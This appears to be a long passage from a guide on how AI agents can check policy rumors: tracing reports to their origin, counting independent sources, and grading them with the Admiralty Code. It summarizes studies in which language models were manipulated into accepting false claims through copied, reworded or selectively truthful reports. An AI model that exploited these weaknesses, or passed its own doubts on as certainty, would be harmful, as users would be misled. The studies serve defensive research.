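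The SEC's website was a much better test. A real approval would have appeared there first, so the lack of one was strong evidence against the post from the first minute. But the SEC was slow to explain the hack there. BrokeAndBroker's *The SEC's Netflix/Reed Hastings Policy* (2024) criticized the agency for taking three days to post Gensler's statement about it. An agent that took the lack of a hacking notice as proof that the account was secure would have been wrong.

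The SEC did approve the funds the next day, as Help Net Security's *SEC’s X account hacked to post fake news of Bitcoin ETF approval* (2024) recorded in an update. The claim needs a date because "The SEC has approved the funds" was false on January 9 and true on January 10. A trader who bought on the fake announcement could have lost money in between.

An agent that finds an important announcement on an official social media account should look for a record of the official action in a second source with a different login. If the user needs to know immediately, the agent can send an accurate alert before the matter is settled: "The SEC's X account has announced an approval, but the SEC's website shows no order."

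### A denial that was accurate for its moment

At the Commission's briefing on July 4, 2025, a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would decide whether to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. Thomas Regnier answered, "There is no pause." He explained that the EU's lawmakers had written the deadlines into the Act and the Commission had to enforce it. This described the law accurately that day and for another year. Regnier never ruled out proposing new deadlines, although his answer sounded like a refusal to seek a delay.

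The rest of the exchange clarified the limits of the denial. In the same answer, Regnier mentioned a simplification package due later that year. Another reporter then noted that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Politico that week that a decision on stopping the clock would come the following month, depending on the progress of technical standards. Regnier did not contradict her. Anyone who saw only the "no pause" quotation missed both the coming decision and the package that might include it. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* covered the same dispute and kept the necessary qualifier "at this stage" in its headline.

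On November 7, Regnier acknowledged that a delay was under consideration. He added that the simplification package would be the right place to address companies' concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The package included the delay when it came out twelve days later, and the delay became law the following July. The European Union's amending regulation lists late technical standards as one reason. Virkkunen had tied the decision to those standards a year earlier, so an agent that read the whole July 2025 briefing would have known to watch their progress.

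An agent should record a denial the same way it records the rumor, noting who denied what, about which stage, and on what date. It also helps to note what could make the denial obsolete. For Regnier's statement, the note might read, "July 4, 2025: existing deadlines stand; check again when the standards decision or the simplification package arrives."

### True fragments and inferred links

By the autumn of 2025, an agent could have collected several accurate facts about the AI Act. The heads of nearly 50 large companies had asked for a two-year delay, the technical standards were late, many member states had missed an August deadline for naming enforcement authorities, and the Commission was preparing a simplification package. As late as November 7, Regnier said that the Commission had made no decision on a delay. An agent could easily have combined the other facts into "the Commission has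 decided to delay the AI Act", adding a decision that none of them reported.

Language models readily combine accurate statements into a claim that those statements don't establish. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors from six news events discussed on Twitter. The models read posts that were individually accurate and together suggested a rumor without establishing it. Twelve of the 14 accepted the rumor more than 65% of the time. In one case, a model read that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died, and concluded with 92% confidence that he was the first victim. In another, a model took a count of 13 people to be a count of 13 hostages.

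Rereading the same posts helped little. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A separate model that reviewed the posts along with all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

Hu and colleagues then tried checking for direct support. For each claim, a classifier looked for at least one post that would establish the claim if the post was accurate. If the posts strongly promoted the claim but none established it, the agent received a warning. The agent could also now answer "uncertain". Across four models, the share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

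It is unclear how much of that gain reflects better judgment. The test contained 158 rumors and 80 claims from ordinary reporting, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a correct answer to a rumor. An agent that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. With the check, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% when the posts used fictional names, and each did worse when the names were real. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models withholding judgment more readily. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, so current ones may be less likely to accept rumors.

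An agent should not reject a claim just because it fails the check for direct support. Direct support appeared in 6.3% of the sets of posts about rumors, but in only 38.8% of those about ordinary claims, so an agent that required it would reject most ordinary claims. Some conclusions properly rest on several facts together. The agent should instead use the check as a reminder to look for a sentence in a source that establishes the claim and, if there is none, to label the link between the evidence and the claim as its own inference.

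For the AI Act, an agent could have written on November 7, 2025: "The Commission says it has made no decision on a delay, but a package due on November 19 could include one." Both parts of that statement came from Regnier's briefing, and the user would have had twelve days' warning.

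## Tracing reports to their origin and counting independent sources

When no official record settles a claim, an agent has to judge it from reports. The number of pages repeating the claim is a poor measure of how much evidence supports it. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose when they use Chinese AI models. Reuters cited three unnamed people and said it was unclear whether the idea was gaining traction. At least six other outlets carried the news. An agent that counted pages would have found at least seven matching reports, although Reuters may have been the only outlet that had spoken to anyone who knew about the plan.

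### Following reports back to their origin

An agent should follow links and attributions back from the page it has until it reaches someone with first-hand access, such as a reporter who interviewed an official or read a draft. In this case, ChinaTechNews (2026), a site about Chinese technology, ran the story under the headline *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* and credited Reuters with reporting it first. CNA (2026) and AsiaOne (2026), two Singaporean outlets, used the same headline and the phrase "three people told Reuters". But an attribution often names only the previous link in the chain, so the agent has to open that page too. For example, Reuters' alert about the tariff pause in April 2025 credited CNBC, which had no source of its own.

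The agent should then put the reports in order of first publication, after converting all times to one time zone. Hindustan Times (2026) published its version of the story at 20:23 Indian time (14:53 UTC), four minutes before ChinaTechNews published at 14:57 UTC. Without the conversion, ChinaTechNews would seem to have published more than five hours earlier. The agent can use the order to work out which outlet could have copied the other, but the order doesn't show that either did.

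To find that out, the agent has to compare the texts. The Jerusalem Post described the plan in almost the same sentence as ChinaTechNews, but named DoorDash as well as Airbnb among the companies affected. The extra name could come from another version of the Reuters story or from the newspaper's own reporting, so the agent should check before it treats the page as a mere copy. Leftovers in a page can help too. ChinaTechNews credited the article to its own staff, but the photograph came from the server of India's Economic Times, and the links led to that newspaper's topic pages. (The site's banner describes it as an "independent source".)

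Shared quotations can also show that two articles have a common origin. If both print the same words from an unnamed official, either one copied the other or both reporters heard the same briefing. A translated report shares no wording with the original, so the agent has to rely on the credit given to the source. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, for example, named Reuters in its headline.

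Finally, the agent draws the chain, with an arrow from each page to the page or person it relied on, and marks every arrow it inferred. It then counts only the end points that have a first-hand basis, so an anonymous post that gives no source is left out. In the Reuters case, the arrows lead to one news organization and three people. The attribution doesn't show whether the three learned of the plan separately, so the number of independent sources is between one and three.

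### Six articles and one anonymous source

An agent needs several of these checks. For example, suppose six articles report that the US Commerce Department will require licenses to export certain AI models.

| Time (UTC) | Article | Stated basis | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 13:05 | Trade newsletter | "A person familiar with the talks" | The reporter's own interview |
| Monday 13:40 | News agency | The newsletter | A summary with no new source |
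| Monday 14:10 | National newspaper | The news agency | The agency's text, word for word |
| Monday 15:30 | Technology site | "Sources" | No link, but the newsletter's quotation and figures in new wording |
| Monday 16:20 | Foreign news site | "US media" | A link to the newspaper |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Law firm's client note | "Multiple outlets" | Links to the newspaper and the technology site |

A search for copied text would merge only the newspaper with the news agency, leaving five apparent sources. Following links would connect everything except the technology site, which would then look like a second origin. The shared quotation suggests that the site rewrote the newsletter, though the agent should mark that connection as inferred. All six articles then trace back to one unnamed person. It is unclear from the newsletter whether that person attended the meeting or heard about it from a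 colleague.

The law firm's note is probably the page most likely to mislead an agent, because lawyers tend to be careful, the note is the newest page, and it describes the claim as confirmed by several outlets.

### Two outlets that speak to the same official

Now suppose the news agency had instead telephoned the same official and heard the same story. The two outlets are independent sources for the claim that the official said it, because the newsletter can't have invented the conversation. But both rely on the official for the claim that the department will require licenses, so they count as one source for it, and both reports are wrong if the official is mistaken or lying. An agent should record the two claims separately and count the sources for each.

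Outlets usually withhold their sources' names, so "a senior official" in two stories may be one person or two. The agent can write "one or two people" in that case. Matching job descriptions, similar quotations and publication within the same hour each make one person or a joint briefing more likely.

A second conversation with the same official is still useful because the official could have corrected or qualified the story, but each further report adds less than a new source would. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were given six reports from two sources and asked for the probability of a yes-or-no fact. Instructing the models to count each source once gave the right answer when all reports from a source were exact duplicates, but it discarded good evidence when the reports erred separately. In the latter case,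 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction and typically about 20 percentage points off when they followed it. Two interviews with one official fall somewhere between these extremes, so a note that reads "same person, separate conversations" is more useful than one that reads "one source".

### How often news outlets copy one another

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. The detector split the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least about 60% of their combined sequences. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28%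 of the archive and many matching articles were missing from it. Most of the 12,243 chains of linked articles involved only two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

The researchers then sorted 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both carried the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both belonged to one media group | 40 |
| One licensed the other's content, or both licensed it from a third party | 22 |
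| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match, such as a shared login page or template | 27 |

Common ownership and licensing account for half of the 123 real cases, and a check for agency credits could easily miss them. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing its drafts. They agreed every time on whether a pair was real copying. Removing lines that recurred across many articles eliminated most false matches and barely changed the overall share. The study doesn't give a separate figure for policy news, and its articles were published before AI rewriting became cheap.

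### How copies changed the models' answers

Metales and colleagues next tested whether models mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. They invented 80 claims, such as a place of birth, about people who don't exist, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models had no information about these people except the reports they were given. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

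| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, two small models that the researchers ran on their own machines, treated copies of a report as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the model accepted every claim that three outlets reported in different words. That is worrying because a report is easy to reword, and new wording is not evidence of where it came from. Paraphrased repetition also swayed answers in *Rational Synthesizers or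 Heuristic Followers?* (2026). *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling models to assess credibility weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

When phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, it chose "unsure" for 68% of the claims after one report, but called 96% of them true after three copies. The models were therefore not simply guessing because they had to answer true or false.

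According to the note, all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note had almost no effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash was weak with three copies but strong with ten, when the model accepted only 20% of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted and accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% after one unlabeled report. It also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated "one source" as a warning that the claim was false. An agent that did this with policy rumors would reject every exclusive report.

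A plain table listing each report's outlet and original source worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Flash, which accepted 42% and 49%. It worked about as well as the note for Pro and had no effect on phi4. All four models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages matter less than how differently the models responded. Developers can't assume, without testing, that a model will use a provenance note sensibly.

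### Reworded copies and the named-entity test

The text detector works well on lightly edited articles. When the researchers removed the dateline, agency credit, first line and last 30% from each of 200 articles, the detector still linked 92% of the edited copies to their originals. But when phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each paraphrased the same 200 articles, it linked none of the paraphrased versions to their originals.

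The researchers therefore tried a measure that ignores wording. A rewrite usually keeps the names, places, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who works separately tends to bring in new ones. Their score is

novelty = (items in the later article that the earlier one lacks) ÷ (all items in the later article),

where an item is a named entity (a name, place, date or figure) or a quotation. If the later article has 20 items and 5 of them are new, its novelty is 0.25. The test treats anything below 0.4 as a copy.

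The method caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and between 81% and 90% of those by the other two models. When phi4 was told to insert a few invented details, the catch rate fell to 74%. The method wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of articles that the researchers had judged independent. Quotations added nothing to the score.

The test does much worse on ordinary journalism. It identified only 17% of 63 pairs in which reporters had worked from the same source, such as a press release or an agency story, because the reporters had each added names and figures. A high score is therefore weak evidence of independence, and the agent should keep looking for a shared source. The test also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed the plan" from "the minister denied the plan", since both contain the same names. A low score is still a good reason to merge two reports.

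Merging reports that share an origin helps models reject false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, ran both detectors, and showed the model only the earliest report from each chain. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% for copies, from 67% to 14% for rewrites, and from 67% to 34% for rewrites with invented details. The figure for copies overstates the benefit, because the same detector had originally found those chains. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims.

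A fixed rule such as "accept after two separate chains" cannot replace judgment. In a simulation where half of the true claims came from one chain, the rule rejected that entire half. It also accepted 57% of the lies that had ten copies each, because it counted every copy the detector missed as a new source. The detector had a 92% chance of catching each copy, so its chance of missing at least one of the ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

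### Weak origins and matched controls

The judges in that experiment saw single sentences, whereas research agents read whole pages that cite one another. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests that situation with 100 scenarios about invented subjects, each with five pages that agree on a claim and all depend on one weak origin. In one scenario, four pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C and describe it as well established. All four cite the blog of a hobbyist who melts scrap in a garage and admits to having no data. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was "widely documented across multiple sources".

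In some scenarios, each page cites the next in a single chain that ends at the origin. In others, every page cites the origin directly. In the rest, two chains look separate but lead to the same origin. Models did worst on the single chains and best, on the whole, when every page cited the origin directly.

For 96 of the scenarios, the researchers also built a matched control in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. For the bronze, the records were a laboratory report and a certified registry entry. The controls are needed because a model that doubted everything would score perfectly on the scenarios with weak origins.

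| Model | Weak-origin claims called established (of 100) | Matched controls called established | Links-only test: one shared origin (of 100) | Links-only test: two separate origins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 89 | 100 |
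| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 50 |

Seven models labeled between 29 and 96 of the weak claims as established, while the other five almost never did and still accepted most of the controls. Across the six worst models, 79% of the mistaken answers cited agreement among several sources. All twelve did well when one page had an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from a single source, so they could use a warning someone else had written.

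The exact failure rates depend heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini failed on 96 of the 100 scenarios drafted by Claude Opus, but on 11 of 30 by o3 and 14 of 30 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The division between the two groups remained, except that the two Qwen models improved sharply on some of the new sets. Sonnet scored lower on the controls, but it often objected that the pages had placeholder addresses, and under a plainer prompt it accepted 94 of 96.

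### Changing only the citation links

A weak origin in these scenarios often includes text that reveals its weakness, as the hobbyist's blog does. A model could reject the claim because of that text without noticing that four pages cite the blog. To tell whether models respond to such text or to the shared origin, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages rested on one origin or two.

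Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave sharply different answers depending on whether the reports shared one origin or had two. GPT-5.5 labeled 4 claims as established with a shared origin and 93 with two origins. Opus went from none to 50, the lowest two-origin count of the three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, went from 18 to 99. Haiku and Sonnet had been almost perfect on the weak-origin scenarios, but they accepted most claims with a shared origin. In the weak-origin scenarios, they had apparently been reacting to the origin's own words.

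In a further version, the origins described themselves as personal guesses. Every model then rejected nearly everything, including claims with two origins.

This distinction matters for policy rumors because a false report in a trade newsletter is rarely labeled as a guess. It reads like any other report, so the agent can judge it only by its links and attributions. A model that does well on obviously weak origins may still count six copies of that newsletter as six sources. All twelve models have newer successors, but Jiao and colleagues point out that developers often use cheap models for the reading in research systems, and most of the cheap models failed this test.

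### Recognizing a shared origin without using it

Some models that failed could identify the shared origin when asked. GPT-4o labeled 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios correctly when asked directly, yet called 72 of the same claims established in its ordinary answers. A smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, labeled all 100 correctly and still called 32 established.

Giving a model more information about the links between reports does not necessarily stop it from calling unverified claims established. On a set of 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini called 22 claims established even when researchers gave it the full citation graph. It called 6 established when they gave it a list of the sources where the citation chains ended, and none when they told it that everything rested on a single unverified origin.

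In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in medicine, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. They asked GPT-5.5 which of two new papers came from a separate trial, and it answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. In separate calls, they added a second paper from the original trial and asked the model to weigh the evidence. It marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. On two further claims, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error rate from four in five to zero.

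Three medical claims is a small sample, but the result is useful because GPT-5.5 had the largest response in the links-only test. A later paper from the same trial contains new analysis, so it looks more like new evidence than a plain copy does. Similarly, follow-up articles about a policy leak add industry reactions and legal background, which can be accurate even though the central claim still comes from the first report.

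An agent should therefore determine how many origins a claim has and write the number down before drafting its answer. It should then refer to that number as it drafts, so that the answer is consistent with it.

### Handing the judgment to the next agent

In many systems, one agent reads the pages and another writes the answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem that the first agent has to pass on one result even when it still has several competing hypotheses, and the second agent doesn't see those doubts.

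Jiao and colleagues measured the loss. One model read the pages and wrote a short briefing, and another answered from the briefing alone. With ordinary prose briefings, four inexpensive OpenAI models each said that between 76 and 96 of the 100 weak claims were established. GPT-4o, one of the four, said this of 76 claims, although it had recognized 97 of the weak origins when asked. When the researchers attached GPT-4o's own label to the briefing, that number fell from 76 to 3.

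The label is part of what the researchers call a provenance record, a structured note that accompanies the claim. Their record has fields for the value, the type of sourcing, whether anyone has verified the claim, and the reason. The sourcing type can be independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. When Claude Opus filled in the record, the four cheaper models called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 controls. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, filled in the record equally well for the weak claims.

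A fixed English sentence worked exactly as well as a computer-code record with the same contents. When the first model explained the sourcing in its own prose, the answering models also made no errors on the weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because the prose sometimes included extra doubts. Keeping later models from rewriting the judgment seems to be what matters.

This also means that the answering models don't correct mistakes in the records. GPT-4.1-mini filled in the records and wrongly described 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently sourced. The answering models called those claims established in 159 of 164 answers, but never did so for weak claims with correct records. A developer should therefore choose the labeling model carefully and test it on well-supported claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labeled every weak claim correctly,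 but only because it called nearly everything weak, and it recognized just 1 of the 96 well-supported controls.

The original record had no label for one genuine source that other pages merely repeat, which is probably the most common situation with a policy rumor. Jiao and colleagues added a field for the number of independent sources to fix this. For the Reuters story on Chinese AI models, an agent's record might look like this:

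| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The administration is considering a duty on US companies to disclose Chinese AI models they use |
| Stage | Under discussion; no draft text known |
| Origin | Reuters, by November 18, 2026 |
| Basis | Three unnamed people |
| Independent sources | One news organization; one to three people |
| Other pages | Six; four name Reuters, two linked by shared headline or text |
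| May be stated as | "Reuters reports, citing three people, that officials are considering..." |
| May not be stated as | "The US will require..." or "multiple outlets confirm..." |

Hu and colleagues, whose tests showed models building rumors out of accurate posts, suggest recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. If a premise later turns out to be wrong, the system can find everything that depended on it. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, uses a similar ledger. Its agents mark outdated entries as superseded instead of deleting them, and write remarks such as "three articles, but all cite the same press release" next to the fact. They record these judgments because their step-by-step reasoning disappears between rounds.

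The handoff tests passed, but each covered only one claim. Nobody has shown that records stay attached to the right sentences in a report with thirty claims, and a policy briefing can easily have that many.

### Missing citations and coordinated outlets

Every page in LaunderBench shows which other pages it cites. Real pages often don't, so an agent has to infer the links from quotations, dates and similar wording, any of which may be missing or misleading. The resulting chain is an estimate, and it may not reach the origin. For the tariff rumor, for example, nobody has found anything earlier than an anonymous post.

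When the original source is missing, weaker models tend to rely on the pages that remain. In a small trial, Jiao and colleagues removed the weak original source and left only pages that repeated its claim confidently. GPT-4o-mini classified 23 of 30 claims as established, and Claude Haiku did so for 5 of the 30. When every page kept the original source's caveat, neither model made this mistake.

Finding the origin may not be enough either. The researchers collected ten real cases in which an unsourced statement on Wikipedia had spread to other sites. GPT-4o-mini rated 7 of the 10 statements as established even when given the original unsourced edit, apparently because it counted the edit as another agreeing source. Claude Opus rated none as established, although it remembered some of the cases from training. An agent that can't find an origin should record "origin not found" and shouldn't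 count the earliest page it has as a source.

Coordination is even harder to detect than copying, because outlets that agree to publish the same false claim but write their own articles leave no copied text or citations to trace. In Metales and colleagues' test with real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of such claims when given all the reports and 61% after the detectors had merged copies. A rule that required two separate chains accepted 99%. The researchers suggest looking beyond the text at who owns the outlets, how close together they published, and whether they share the same errors. Journalists use these signals, but the researchers did not test them.

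Several reports can share one origin without anyone acting dishonestly. A government press office that wants to test public reaction to a plan can brief five reporters separately in one afternoon, and each will honestly write that an official confirmed it. The five stories are good evidence that the office wants people to hear about the plan. But the reporters may have learned nothing from outside that office, so an agent should record five reports and one possible origin. It should then look for a document, or someone elsewhere in government, that could show whether the plan is real.

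## Grading the source and the claim separately

After tracing a rumor to its origin, an agent still has to decide how far to trust that origin. Intelligence services have a standard notation for this, the Admiralty Code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO doctrine still uses. An analyst gives each report a source grade, which is a letter from A to F, and a claim grade, which is a number from 1 to 6 that rates how credible the claim is given the other evidence about it. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

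### The letters and the numbers

NATO's 2003 standard bases the letters on the source's record.

| Letter | Label | The source's record |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right |
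| E | Unreliable | Has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | None, because the source is new |

The numbers depend on how the claim fits with other information.

| Number | Label | The other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A separate source has reported the same thing |
| 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make it likely, but their independence is uncertain |
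| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with what is known |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with what is known |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with established behavior |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean the analyst lacks information, not that the report is bad. If a developer stores the letters as a ranking from one to six, a newsletter the agent has never read will rank below a source that has repeatedly been wrong.

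A grade of 1 requires a separate source, so six copies of one story don't qualify. Many policy stories that appear in several outlets should get a 2 at best, because the outlets may all have relied on the same official.

### Why the two grades are separate

An agent can't tell whether a claim is true from its source's reliability alone. Before January 9, 2024, an agent could reasonably have given the SEC's X account an A. The false post about bitcoin funds that day conflicted with the SEC's own website, so the claim deserved a 5. An A5 report should prompt an agent to check whether someone has taken over the source. If the report is an E1, such as a gossip site repeating something that two independent newsrooms have established, the agent can cite the newsrooms instead. An agent that recorded both reports as "medium confidence" would lose this difference.

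Separate grades also keep a source's record accurate. If an agent accepts a claim because a trusted outlet published it, then counts the claim as a success for the outlet, the outlet's grade will rise even though nobody has checked the claim.

### Four policy reports, graded

Suppose four reports arrive about a plan by the US Commerce Department to require licenses for exporting certain AI models. The department has discussed such licenses in public, so the plan is plausible. If the agent grades each report as though it had arrived alone, these grades would be reasonable:

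| Report | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule published in the Federal Register | A1 | Publication is itself the official act, so other sources have nothing left to confirm |
| A named reporter citing two officials | B2 | The reporter has a good record on the department, but the officials may have heard the plan from the same person |
| A leaked PDF of unknown origin | F3 | Nobody knows who wrote it, but the contents are plausible |
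| An anonymous headline account | F3 | The account has no record and gives no source, but the claim is plausible |

The A1 grade applies only to the claim that the department has issued a rule with this text. If the rule's introduction predicts that companies will bear little cost, that prediction is a separate claim and needs its own grade.

The reporter's B applies only to the reporter's account of what the officials said. The officials are unnamed, so the agent can't look up their record and should give them an F. If the story showed that they worked in different offices and had learned of the plan separately, the claim grade could rise to 1.

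A leaked document's grade can change within hours. Anyone who found Anthropic's draft AI bill on a forum in October 2026, with no indication of who wrote it, should have graded it F3. Once Anthropic confirmed that the draft was real, the claim that the company had circulated it warranted an A1.

The headline account gets the same grade as the PDF, even though the PDF has names, dates and job titles that an agent can check against known facts and the one-line post has nothing comparable. The code can't record that difference, so the agent should note it beside the grade. A large following doesn't justify a better letter, as the "Walter Bloomberg" account's false tariff headline showed. If an account mostly copies headlines, the agent should find and grade the source it copied.

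### How people use the code

Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but they often don't. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that people most often assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Research by Miron and colleagues a decade later suggested that people used the source's reliability as a clue to the claim's credibility, but not the reverse. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) cites evidence that officers see reliability and credibility as strongly correlated but treat credibility as more important. These findings are compatible if officers let the source influence the number they assign and then rely mainly on that number.

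People also read the codes inconsistently. In 1975, Samet gave US Army captains reports about two camps, with different grades such as A3 for one and C1 for the other, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. In a separate task, the captains assigned a probability to each code. A captain who found A3 more convincing than C1 in the first task should have given it a higher probability in the second. In about a third of cases, the captains gave the two codes equal probabilities or reversed the order, and the vast majority of captains did so at least once.

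A later test involved 74 intelligence analysts, 52 of them Canadian and 22 British, followed by 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes with no report attached. For each code, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Overall, the letter and the number influenced the ratings about equally.

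The wording of the question changed that balance. When the researchers asked about trustworthiness, the analysts favored the better source in all three pairs of codes that set source against claim: A5 over E1, A3 over C1, and C5 over E3. When they asked about accuracy, the analysts rated E1 slightly above A5 and showed no clear preference in the other two pairs. The public answered much as the analysts did, although only 13% of them had come across the scales before, compared with 62% of the analysts. In both groups, the accuracy rating was the only one that consistently predicted whether people would use the information. A developer who wants a claim grade should therefore ask a model how likely the claim is to be true, not how trustworthy the report is. (The experiments tested people, so whether models react to the wording in the same way is a guess.)

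It is unclear whether mismatched grades such as A5 make judgments less stable. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported in 2023 that analysts who rated the same code twice gave more similar answers when its letter and number matched. This may be because their measure of error tended to be lower for answers near 0 or 100, where people usually place A1 and E5.

The study of 74 analysts instead used a measure that slightly penalizes extreme answers. By that measure, answers were most stable for partly mismatched codes such as A3 and C1, and least stable for matching codes. A reanalysis of the 2023 data, from 57 analysts, also found the least error on partly mismatched codes. Since the two measures are biased in opposite directions, the fairest comparison is between codes that people rate near the middle of the scale. Among these, answers for C3 were more stable than those for E1, but not clearly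 more stable than those for A5. This is weak evidence that mismatched grades cause trouble, and it gives an agent no reason to avoid them.

Two other studies examined whether analysts revise their judgments when they learn how reliable their sources are. One gave analysts a few pieces of intelligence and sorted the sources into two levels of reliability. The other used more sources and a five-point scale, and its analysts were less likely to change their judgment significantly. Either the larger amount of information or the different scale could explain this result.

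If an agent downgrades a source, it should list every claim that depends on that source and grade each one again. US analysts failed to do this with a known fabricator's report on Iraqi weapons laboratories, and an agent with hundreds of notes could easily make the same mistake.

### The case against the code and the case for keeping it

Critics object that the labels are vague. The code doesn't specify how often a "usually reliable" source is right, so one analyst may grade a source B while another grades it C. A single letter also combines honesty with competence. An honest official who misunderstood a meeting and a lobbyist who lied about it might both get a D, although an agent could learn more by asking the official a better question. Icard has proposed replacing the code with a nine-category grid that classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate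 or false.

The code contains no probabilities either, and converting the grades into numbers doesn't fix this. Suppose a developer scores the letters A to E from 1 to 5 and adds the claim grade. A5, C3 and E1 all come to 6, despite describing very different situations. The calculation also assumes that the step from A to B is as large as the step from D to E, which the definitions don't support, and it has no sensible value for F or a claim grade of 6. Samet's captains assigned probabilities to the codes so inconsistently that a conversion table based on their answers would look more precise than it was. An agent gets a better estimate by counting how often a source's similar claims have proved true.

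The main argument for the code is that it makes reports comparable. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, the Admiralty wanted uniform reports so that it could compare information about the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. An agent that follows a regulation for a year has the same need, especially if several models take turns writing its notes. Software can also store and search the grades easily. An online repository, *Admiralty Scale*, provides the letters and numbers as machine-readable tags with readable descriptions. Jiao and colleagues' tests of handoffs between models also support fixed labels over free-form explanations.

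These arguments justify keeping the code as an index to the evidence. A user can sort a list of rumors by grade to see which ones deserve attention. But the grade needs a sentence of explanation beside it, because a user can't tell from "F3" alone whether the agent has a 40-page document or a one-line post.

### What US analysts must write about their sources

US intelligence agencies require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version dates from January 22, 2015, according to a list kept by FAS, a US nonprofit. ODNI's *ICD 203*, which sets general standards for analysis, refers analysts to ICD 206 for these descriptions.

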